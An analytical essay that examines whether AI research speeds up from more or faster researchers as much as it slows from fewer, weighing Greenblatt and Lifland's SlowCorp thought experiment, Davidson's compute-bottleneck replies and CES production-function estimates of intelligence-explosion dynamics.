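# Are returns to AI research labour asymmetric? Losses from fewer or slower researchers against gains from more or better ones

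## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Research labour is the thinking and engineering work that goes into making better AI systems, whether people or AI systems do it. Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI would improve if a laboratory suddenly had far more of this labour but no more computing power. One way to estimate this is to ask how much slower progress would be with far less labour. That works only if the returns to labour are symmetric, meaning that multiplying the labour by some factor would speed research up as much as dividing it by the same factor would slow it down. If the returns are asymmetric, a laboratory's progress could slow greatly with a tenth of its researchers but speed up only a little with ten times as many.

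The reversal is important in current arguments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that progress could then speed up radically. To show why the speed-up could be large, they point out that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Few people would dispute that, but inferring a large gain from it also requires assuming symmetry. The passage gives no separate argument for this assumption, and the article later lists several frictions that could make it false.

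### How a laboratory makes algorithmic progress

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two broad ways that AI systems get better. Developers can use more computing power and data, or they can improve the software, which includes the architecture of the neural network, the training algorithm, the choice of data, and the code around a finished model that lets it use tools. Algorithmic progress is software improvement measured by the computing power it saves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. According to that paper, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Estimates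 of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold for the main stage of training alone to tenfold for the whole process.

The work behind such gains goes in cycles. A researcher suspects that a change to the training procedure will help, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, reads the results and decides whether to try again at a larger size. Changes that keep helping go into the next big training run. Thinking, coding and interpreting results use research labour, while training the trial models uses experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The central dispute about fixed computing power is how far better thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*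 (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that the answer depends heavily on whether progress needs experiments at the largest scale.

Until recently, staff and chips grew together. Cunningham and colleagues report that each year from 2023 to 2025, total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Automation would break that pattern, because a laboratory can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

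Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the resulting workforce. They calculate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers such companies now employ. Hardware stays "nearly fixed" relative to this jump in labour, because chips multiplying 3.3-fold a year need almost six years to grow a thousandfold.

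The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much compute to run as today's models. Forethought considers a much less favourable start, in which a system must "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improved. AI labour also uses the same stock of chips as experiments, so an automated laboratory would have to divide its chips between the two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

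### Number, speed and quality

"More labour" can mean more researchers working at the same time, researchers who each work faster, or better researchers, who choose more promising ideas and waste fewer experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland vary all three in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares three imagined companies.

Number is the weakest of these in one respect, because doubling everything that goes into research doesn't guarantee twice the output. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, whereas a bakery that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as much bread by doing the same thing twice. Extra researchers help only so far as somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and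 combine the results. Some work can't be divided, and Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because the improvements have to go through several rounds of design and testing, one after another.

Serial speed is how quickly one worker gets through steps that must follow each other. If each of a project's twelve steps depends on the result of the one before, twelve times as many people may not shorten it at all, while one person who works twelve times as fast could finish a year's project in a month. However, a faster researcher still has to wait for computers to finish, and large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

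Quality is the hardest to measure, because doubling headcount or speed has an obvious meaning but it is unclear what makes a researcher twice as good. Forethought converts quality into quantity by counting an improvement in capability as a doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. Cunningham and colleagues similarly calculate a number of effective researchers by multiplying the compute that runs AI workers by the workers' capability raised to a power. These conversions are convenient, but they can hide the dispute over whether more researchers can substitute for better ones. Chan and colleagues grant that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius, in which case no conversion rate between number and quality holds across the whole range.

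A laboratory's returns could therefore be symmetric for changes in researchers' speed but asymmetric for changes in their number. Anyone making a claim about "labour" in general needs to specify whether the number, speed or quality of researchers is changing, or what mixture of these.

### What counts as an asymmetry

When equal numbers of researchers are added or removed, diminishing returns make the loss in pace larger than the gain, because each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Suppose that a laboratory of 1,000 people makes progress at a pace proportional to the square root of its headcount. Hiring another 750 people would raise the pace by 32%, while losing 750 would lower it by 50%.

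Multiplying and dividing the workforce gives a different result. Quadrupling it to 4,000 people doubles the laboratory's pace, and cutting it to a quarter, or 250 people, halves the pace. The returns are therefore symmetric in proportional terms, even though they diminish at every point. The proportional comparison is the relevant one here because automation would multiply labour, perhaps a thousandfold, and the reverse thought experiment divides it.

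Stated exactly: let F(L) be the pace of algorithmic progress with labour L and with computing power fixed, and let k be a factor larger than 1. The gain from multiplying labour by k is the ratio F(kL)/F(L). The loss from dividing labour by k is the ratio F(L)/F(L/k). Returns are proportionally symmetric at that factor if the two ratios are equal, and asymmetric in the sense that worries forecasters if the loss ratio is larger. (The opposite asymmetry, with gains larger than losses, is also possible.)

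The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage change in output that a one per cent change in the input causes, with the other inputs fixed. Cunningham and colleagues note that this equals the local slope of the curve of output against the input on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal factors. If output is labour raised to a constant power, the elasticity equals that power at every level of labour, so for the square root it is always 0.5.

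On such axes, multiplying labour by k takes us as far to the right of today's position as dividing it by k takes us to the left. The gain is how much the curve rises over the first move, and the loss is how much it falls over the second. The loss is larger exactly when the curve is steeper, on average, to the left of today's position than to the right. The slope is the elasticity of progress to labour, so proportional asymmetry means that this elasticity is lower, on average, above today's level of labour than below it. If the elasticity falls steadily as labour grows, there is asymmetry at every k, and if it is constant, there is none.

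Three shapes cover most of the positions people take. A straight line on logarithmic axes has a constant slope, so its returns are symmetric for changes of any size. A bending curve starts steep and flattens gradually as labour grows. A plateau rises until labour reaches some level, beyond which more workers add nothing. The table gives an invented example of each, with the pace as a multiple of today's.

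| Shape | Labour ÷ 100 | Labour ÷ 4 | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: √L | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Bending curve: 2L/(1 + L) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| Plateau: √L until labour reaches 16 times today's, flat afterwards | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4 |

The straight line and the bending curve have the same slope, 0.5, at today's level of labour, so a laboratory that measured only the effect of hiring a few more people could not tell them apart. Yet a hundredfold increase in labour gives a tenfold speed-up on the straight line and slightly less than a twofold speed-up on the bending curve. The bending curve is a case of the CES production function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. The plateau is symmetric at a factor of 4 but highly asymmetric at a factor of 100, so evidence of symmetry over a modest range would not settle what full automation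 does.

Economists have mostly assumed the straight line. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with a formula in which labour has a constant elasticity of 0.8 and computing power one of 0.2. At 0.8, ten times the labour would multiply output by 6.3, and a tenth of the labour would divide it by 6.3. The fit is reasonably accurate, which is some evidence for the straight line. But the formula (a Cobb-Douglas function) always gives a straight line on these axes, and in those decades labour never grew a thousandfold while computing power stayed constant.

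Trammell thinks the straight line is implausible at the far end. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could advance technology as fast as anyone liked, which the robot factory rules out. He proposes that effective research is limited by either the research effort itself or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and recombine it, whichever is scarcer. Adding researchers therefore eventually stops helping, though better tools for coordinating AI agents would raise this plateau. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a plateau, but with returns diminishing gradually before it. A growing population of AI researchers takes on the most easily divided tasks first, so each further task is harder to divide, until newcomers have almost nothing useful to do and progress has to wait for experiments that must run in series. Both arguments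 are about the number of researchers, and neither shows where today's laboratories are on the curve. A plateau that begins at a million times today's workforce would hardly matter to a forecast.

### Pace and accumulated progress

All of the above concerns the pace of progress at one moment. Progress accumulated over years behaves differently, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are found. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. In their best-known example, keeping computer chip density doubling at the same regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as in the early 1970s.

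The usual way to write down both effects is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents it,

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology (in this case, algorithmic efficiency), dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers would add this month. When it is below 1, people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. Economists call this stepping on toes. The exponent β measures fishing out, which is how much harder this year's discoveries make next year's. Both effects are called diminishing returns, but only λ is the elasticity that the question of asymmetry is about. The equation treats λ as constant, so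 anyone who uses the equation assumes symmetry from the start.

Confusing pace with accumulation can make returns look asymmetric when they are not. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a fixed workforce adds the same absolute amount to efficiency every year. Suppose efficiency is 1 today and the present workforce adds 1 a year. After three years efficiency is 4, or two doublings. Four times the workforce adds 2 a year and reaches 7, or 2.8 doublings. A quarter of the workforce adds 0.5 a year and reaches 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. Quadrupling the workforce therefore multiplies the number of doublings by 1.4, while quartering it divides the number by 1.5, even though the elasticity is the same in both cases.

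The illusion disappears if we instead compare how long each workforce takes to reach the same level. The present workforce takes three years to reach 4, the larger one takes a year and a half, and the smaller one takes six years. A fair test of symmetry should compare either the time to a common goal or the pace from a common starting point.

The values of λ and β are poorly known. Chan and colleagues average central estimates for three subfields of AI research and get β = 1.01 and λ = 1.40. This value of λ is odd because it would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, and Ord's version of the equation does not allow λ to exceed 1. Computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips. Chan and colleagues say this could make estimates of the returns to research too high.

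### Why a speed-up need not become an explosion

Even if returns were symmetric and automation made research ten times faster on the day it arrived, progress could slow down again afterwards. A software intelligence explosion also requires that better algorithms speed up the search for still better ones, by making AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run. This feedback must speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

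Forethought illustrates the contest with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month on fixed hardware, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and then just over 1 month. Efficiency in the model then becomes infinite after eight months, though real-world limits would prevent this. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the papers needed per doubling grow less or more than twofold each time.

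A fizzle can still bring rapid progress at first. In one of Forethought's cases, software doubles within a month of full automation and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Capability, as Forethought defines it, still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Greenblatt and Lifland also accept that a large initial acceleration could fade as returns diminish, but they doubt it would fade before delivering several years' worth of progress.

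A speed-up without an explosion may already be under way. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but they work out what would follow if it were true. Spread over the rise in model capability since early 2025, it would mean 9 per cent more research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They roughly calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 per cent per point, and they expect the 9 per cent to rise as models improve.

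An explosion can also happen without an initial jump. In the equation above, if AI systems do all the research and their number grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. Using the averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly today's, progress would be ten times faster within a year and a half. They stress how uncertain this is. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio of λ to β extends below 1, where progress would not accelerate.

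The calculation also holds λ constant while the AI workforce grows several hundredfold, so the shape of the curve matters here too. Each round of feedback increases labour further, into a range where nobody has measured the elasticity. With those averages, a 28 per cent fall in λ would be enough to end the acceleration. On the bending curve in the table, the elasticity falls by 60 per cent as labour quadruples.

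## The thought experiment of the slow company

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt argued that people's views about how much a laboratory would lose with fewer, slower and weaker staff should constrain what they expect from automation. The argument appears in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which also published the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. Greenblatt wrote most of the post, with help from Eli Lifland.

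### Three companies with the same computing power

The article compares three imaginary companies, each with a total of 10 million H100-years of computing power. (An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-year is the work one does in a year.) The last row of the table is the number of chips divided by the number of researchers.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
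| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like the median at a leading AI company | Mixed, like a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

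NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. About 300 of its 4,000 staff have worked in AI for a long time, and it may employ a fifth of the thousand best people in the field. Most of the rest are ordinary technology workers it hired within a few years.

The different lengths of time represent different working speeds. AutomatedCorp represents a company that has one year, 10 million chips and 200,000 copies of an AI system, each of which works 50 times as fast as a person. Each copy does 50 years of work in that year, so Greenblatt and Lifland give the company 50 years and a fiftieth of the chips, which leaves the total computing power unchanged. SlowCorp represents a company whose staff work 50 times more slowly and so do about a week's work in a year. The slowdown applies only to AI researchers, because if everybody on Earth worked 50 times more slowly, the chip factories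 would slow down too and computing power would no longer be fixed.

Several assumptions favour AutomatedCorp. Its AI workers generate ideas as varied as those of a human research community, although in practice copies of one system might all miss the same things. Each worker needs only about ten H100s to run at full speed, so the whole workforce uses a fifth of the company's chips. The company also has algorithms good enough to train a model roughly comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week on 100 H100s. The scenario therefore describes a time somewhat after full automation, when the cost of running AI researchers has already fallen. The workers' speed is less extreme than it looks, because a factor of three comes from working around the clock and part of the rest comes from easier coordination.

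### What the authors guess

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or roughly five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. That would make NormalCorp at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. They expect AutomatedCorp to be at least roughly ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. At that rate, AutomatedCorp would make a year of NormalCorp's progress in about two and a half weeks.

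They present both numbers as guesses and derive neither from data. The 10 is a lower bound and the 20 is a best estimate, so the difference doesn't mean the authors expect the gain to exceed the loss. The comparison does use a fair measure, the time each company takes to reach the same point.

The second jump is also much larger than the first. Total working time rises 250-fold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp (five times the people for about 50 times as long) and 2,500-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. The second jump is deliberately larger, to allow for the smaller contribution of each extra worker in a big organisation, and the accompanying discussion covers further corrections for start-up time and talent. Leaving quality aside, a tenfold gain from 250 times the working time implies an average elasticity of 0.42, and a twentyfold gain from 2,500 times implies 0.38, so the two guesses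 lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

A small survey cited in Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) offers a rough check. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its top employee rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. The researchers at SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp differ in quality by roughly this much, and the guesses of 10 and 20 together make AutomatedCorp 200 times as fast as SlowCorp. If better researchers account for a factor of six, the remaining factor of about 33 has to come from 625,000 times as much working time. That is plausible, but the check only compares one set of guesses with another.

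In the comments under the article, Greenblatt says that a software intelligence explosion looks likely to anyone who expects an acceleration of more than about 15 times in this scenario, so the choice between 10 and 20 matters. One commenter accepted his reasoning but thought 10 more likely than 20, because large projects are hard to divide and manage.

### From the loss to the gain, and back

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

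1. With the same total computing power, SlowCorp would make far less algorithmic progress than NormalCorp.
2. Nothing marks out today's number, speed and quality of researchers as the point where more labour stops helping.
3. Therefore AutomatedCorp, whose advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's advantage over SlowCorp, should be faster than NormalCorp by a comparable factor.

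The first premise is less controversial. The second has to rule out, or at least make unlikely, a curve that flattens just above today's level of labour.

Greenblatt and Lifland point out that the argument also works in reverse. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve nearly as much as NormalCorp should expect little from AutomatedCorp. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who thinks AutomatedCorp would be only twice as fast as NormalCorp should think SlowCorp would be half as fast as NormalCorp. The sceptic would then have to believe that 800 average engineers with enough chips could do in a week what 4,000 people, including some of the best in the world, do in six months.

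Some people might accept this, perhaps because they think AI research depends mostly on chips, or that large numbers can make up for slow thinking, so that a company with slow staff would hire a hundred times as many. The second defence changes the thought experiment, since SlowCorp has fewer people than NormalCorp. It also implies that slower staff would greatly increase spending on wages relative to chips, in which case it would be an odd coincidence that leading companies now spend broadly similar amounts on the two.

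According to this argument, a forecaster can consistently expect a large loss and a large gain, or a small loss and a small gain, but expecting a large loss and a small gain requires a specific reason why returns should fall off around the present level of labour. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several possible reasons. One is the objection that labour without chips is like water without land to a wheat farmer, but they doubt that it makes a big difference.

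### The slow aliens

Greenblatt supports the second premise with a story about aliens. They have about as much computing power as we do, but they think 50 times more slowly, and their AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. For them, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be much like moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is for us. An alien sceptic could argue that alien laboratories already get nearly everything they can out of their chips, so faster researchers would hardly help, but the sceptic would be wrong if SlowCorp really is far behind NormalCorp.

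Greenblatt concludes that we should make basically the same guess for both jumps unless we can distinguish our position from that of researchers in SlowCorp's world. He says we could do this with an experiment that varies labour and records what happens, or with a detailed understanding of how AI research works, which might show that returns diminish right around the present level. He doubts that anyone could reliably reach such an understanding without experiments. Anyone who claims to have it must also believe that researchers in SlowCorp's world would see something different and so reach a different conclusion.

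This argument relies on not knowing one's own position, and its strength depends on a quantity that the story leaves out. Suppose six civilisations have the same chips, and each is ahead of the previous one by a jump in labour of this kind. If each of the first three jumps makes research ten times faster and the last two add nothing, the second, third and fourth civilisations would all lose badly from a downgrade, so each could argue as Greenblatt does. The second and third would be right to expect a large gain from an upgrade, but the fourth would be wrong.

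If returns lasted for ten jumps instead of three, nine of the ten civilisations that could make the argument would be right, but if they lasted for only one, the single civilisation that could make it would be wrong. Since we don't know our place in the row, we can't work out our odds of being right without some idea of how many jumps the returns last for, which is close to what the dispute is about.

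The thought experiment shows that we can't be sure more labour would add little unless we know that we are the last civilisation for which the previous jump helped a lot. But a civilisation that knows only how much the last jump helped should expect somewhat less from the next, because it might be that last civilisation. So our estimate should cover a wide range, with a substantial chance of a tenfold gain or more and some chance of very little.

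### Whether a laboratory can tell where it stands

Greenblatt had used a shorter version of the story earlier, in an exchange with Davidson about the Forethought note, with aliens who think ten times more slowly than people. Davidson had estimated how far extra labour could speed up research by assuming that labour and computing power matter equally at the start. Greenblatt objected that any civilisation could make that assumption, however unbalanced its resources. He imagined a world with all of our chips and a single researcher, a slow thinker of median ability called Bob. Using the same formula and numbers, forecasters there could conclude that billions of superintelligent workers would speed up research only about fourfold, even though real laboratories are already far more than four times as fast as Bob. Greenblatt also imagined the opposite case, with today's staff but only a man with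 an abacus for computing.

Davidson replied that people in such worlds would notice their situation. Bob's company would pay almost nothing for more chips, because Bob cannot use the ones he already has, and the company with the abacus would pay almost nothing for another AI researcher. The slow aliens would be closer to Bob's position. They wouldn't ask for more chips, because they would lack the time to write code for all the experiments their existing chips could run.

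Davidson granted that it would be a "weird empirical coincidence" if labour helped a great deal up to today's level and not much beyond it, but he argued that we can check whether this is so by looking at what laboratories want more of. AI researchers do ask for more chips, and laboratories pay very high salaries for the best people, which suggests that both inputs still have some value at the margin.

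Plenty of evidence suggests that AI companies want more research labour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, notes that companies with a lot of computing power also pay exorbitant sums for top researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Laboratories now also buy research labour by paying for the computing power to run AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

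Commenters on the exchange questioned the use of salaries as evidence. One argued that famous researchers are valuable partly because they impress investors, who cannot judge talent directly, so hiring them helps a company raise money for more chips. This is a problem for Davidson's inference, since part of the salary would then pay for something other than research. The same commenter argued that a company earns most of its profit while its model is ahead of its rivals' models, so even a small gain in speed can justify enormous pay. This second argument is less of a problem, because the effect it describes raises the value of extra chips as much as the value of extra people and leaves the comparison between them unchanged.

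The larger difficulty is that spending shows only the slope of the curve at today's level of labour, and a straight line and a bending curve can have the same slope there. To tell them apart, we would need to know how much the slow aliens would pay for more chips. If the curve bends because labour and chips are each of little use without the other, aliens who are badly short of labour would find extra chips nearly worthless, whereas if it is a straight line they would still want them.

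Davidson came to doubt that the aliens would be indifferent to extra chips. They could use the chips to search automatically through possible network designs, or to run all their experiments at a large scale from the start. He also pointed out that evolution produced brains through an enormous amount of trial and error and almost no thought. He called the aliens probably the strongest argument against the position he was exploring, that large experiments are the scarce input. He didn't think the argument was devastating, because a defender could still insist that more computing power would be useless to the aliens.

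These doubts weaken his reply more than he admitted. He argued that we differ from the slow aliens because we want more chips and they would not. If the aliens would want more chips too, our demand doesn't distinguish us from them. It then shows only what everyone already accepted, that we are not in the position of Bob or the company with the abacus.

### A company that grew up with the shortage

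Another objection concerns the first premise. A commenter under the article pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher and asked what anyone would do with so many. An ordinary large training run takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one. Another commenter noted that its chips would sit idle whenever its staff stopped to think, so a single day spent deciding what to run would waste a seventh of the company's computing power.

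According to the first commenter, the main problem is that today's methods suit today's ratio of labour to computing power. The ratio has changed enormously over the past decade or so, but gradually, and researchers adapted along the way. SlowCorp receives 250 times as many chips per person overnight, and the commenter expected it to collapse almost at once.

A company that had always been short of researchers would have learned to spread training over far more chips, so that its biggest runs finished in a day. It would have automated routine work such as testing many combinations of training settings. It might also have started a year or two earlier on models that improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply. The commenter still expected such a company to be slower than today's laboratories, but drastically faster than a SlowCorp dropped into today's world.

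SlowCorp is therefore at a disadvantage both because it has less labour and because its methods don't fit its situation. AutomatedCorp has more labour, but its methods don't fit its situation either, at least initially. Only SlowCorp's loss from having less labour should have a counterpart in AutomatedCorp's gain. Suppose SlowCorp would be 30 times slower than NormalCorp, but a company that had developed under the same shortage would be only ten times slower. The corresponding gain for AutomatedCorp is then a factor of ten. If SlowCorp collapsed and achieved nothing, its loss would be infinite, but that wouldn't imply that AutomatedCorp must be infinitely fast.

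The two companies also differ in how much time they have to adapt. Davidson's note reports Charles Jones's suggestion that a sudden influx of labour helps little at first, because existing production methods cannot use it, and helps more once people invent methods that can. Davidson thinks that fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks. AutomatedCorp has 50 years' worth of thinking time to find better methods, whereas SlowCorp has only a week. Poor methods would hold SlowCorp back for its whole existence and AutomatedCorp only briefly, so the comparison as written exaggerates the loss much more than the gain.

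This means that a sudden loss of researchers is a poor guide to the effect of having fewer researchers over the long run, and that automation is more like the long-run case. It doesn't mean that returns to labour are asymmetric. It does weaken the argument, because people are confident about the first premise when they picture today's research with most of the staff gone, but the relevant comparison is with a research culture that never existed. The commenter tried to imagine that culture but had no intuitions about it and gave up. Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of ten may still be right for that culture, but the fact that people readily accept a large loss for SlowCorp is not much evidence that it is.

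### How fast the chips run

Expressing speed as extra time creates another difficulty. If AutomatedCorp literally had 50 years, it could spend five of them on a single training run with 50,000 chips. The company it represents has only one year, so it would have to fit the same run into about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if it can divide the work among that many. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from such long runs, and any trouble SlowCorp would have spreading its work over 500 million chips.

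One commenter couldn't follow that instruction. Ten times as many chips usually won't make a training run ten times faster, because the chips have to exchange data and the connections between them limit the speed. The commenter proposed a different SlowCorp with 200,000 chips and 50 years, whose 800 employees work a single four-hour session each year. They would do about as much work as the original SlowCorp's employees and use the same total computing power, but long training runs could finish between sessions. The commenter expected this SlowCorp to achieve a lot more than the original, though still far less than AutomatedCorp.

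Greenblatt suggested that the original version could also be imagined with 10 million chips at each of the three companies, where SlowCorp's chips run 50 times faster than real ones and AutomatedCorp's run 50 times slower. The commenter replied that SlowCorp would then also need networks, data collection and parts deliveries that were 50 times faster, and admitted being unable to ignore this when thinking about a company that lasts a week. Greenblatt thought most of these things matter little to a year of AI progress.

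Readers who forget the instruction are likely to underrate SlowCorp, because they picture staff who cannot finish a training run, and to overrate AutomatedCorp, because they picture runs that last for years. Both mistakes make their guesses too high. It is simpler to give every company one calendar year and 10 million ordinary chips, and to vary only the researchers' speed. A three-month training run then feels like less than two days to SlowCorp's staff and like twelve and a half years to AutomatedCorp's.

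Hardware speed may be a source of real asymmetry. Suppose that a research project consists half of thinking and coding and half of waiting for results, one after the other. If the researchers become ten times slower, the project takes 5.5 times as long. If they become ten times faster, it takes 55 per cent of the original time, a 1.8-fold increase in pace, and however fast they become, the pace cannot more than double. These figures understate the gain if researchers can do other useful work while they wait, or can learn the same things from shorter runs. AutomatedCorp's staff would have a strong reason to look for such methods, since every result from a large run would be years away on their own timescale.

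## Why fixed computing power may cap the gain from more labour

Even researchers who never had to wait for a result would need chips to test their ideas, and a laboratory with fixed computing power has a limited number of them. Greenblatt and Lifland raise this objection to their own argument by comparing research with growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would harvest far less from the same land, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly increase the harvest.

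Whether losing researchers hurts more than adding them helps depends on how many a company already has relative to its computing power. A company with too few would gain a great deal from hiring more. But a company that spends its money sensibly should be near the point where another dollar of salaries helps about as much as another dollar of chips. If it then lost most of its researchers, many of its chips would sit idle. If it hired a great many more, the new researchers would lack the chips to run their experiments.

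If AI research needed labour and computing power in fixed proportions, a laboratory with the right balance of the two would lose 99 per cent of its output if it lost 99 per cent of its labour, but would gain nothing from a hundred times the labour. AI research is more flexible. Careful researchers can learn more from each experiment, and a laboratory short of researchers can use its spare chips for cruder searches. The size of the asymmetry depends on how far labour and computing power can replace each other.

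### A formula with a ceiling

Economists usually describe such cases with the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). In the form that Tom Davidson uses in his note for Forethought, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Applied to AI research, Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is computing power and L is research labour. All three are measured as multiples of today's values, so Y = 1 when K = L = 1. The weight α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of progress with respect to computing power at today's mix of inputs, and 1 − α is the elasticity with respect to labour. If α is 0.5, one per cent more labour would speed up algorithmic progress by about 0.5 per cent today.

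The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. It equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α). The rigid wheat farm is the limit in which σ falls to 0.

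If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, because L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L. Y therefore approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). If α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so no amount of labour could make research more than four times as fast as today. Doubling computing power would double the ceiling.

The formula has no matching floor. As L falls towards zero, L^ρ grows without limit and outweighs the computing term, so the pace eventually falls in proportion to labour. The elasticity to labour therefore falls steadily from nearly 1 when labour is very scarce to nearly 0 when it is very plentiful. As a result, dividing labour by any factor slows the pace by a larger factor than multiplying labour by the same amount speeds it up.

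### How large the asymmetry would be

The table assumes equal weights and fixed computing power. The ceilings follow Davidson, and we calculated the gains and losses from his formula. A gain of 2.4 means research becomes 2.4 times as fast, and a loss of 4.1 means it slows to 1/4.1 of today's pace.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling | Gain from 10 times the labour | Loss from a tenth | Gain from 1,000 times | Loss from a thousandth |
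|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 500 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 266 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 206 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 96 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 17.6 | 57 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 3.2 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

With equal weights, the gain multiplied by the loss always equals the factor by which labour changes, so a smaller gain means a larger loss. In the last row the gain and loss are equal, which gives the straight line on logarithmic axes. The first row is the bending curve used earlier as an invented example.

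The row for −0.4 is the most disputed. It limits the speedup from more labour to a factor of 5.7. A thousandfold increase in labour makes research about five times as fast, while a thousandfold cut slows it by a factor of 206. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a twentyfold gain, which is incompatible with this row because it is more than three times the limit.

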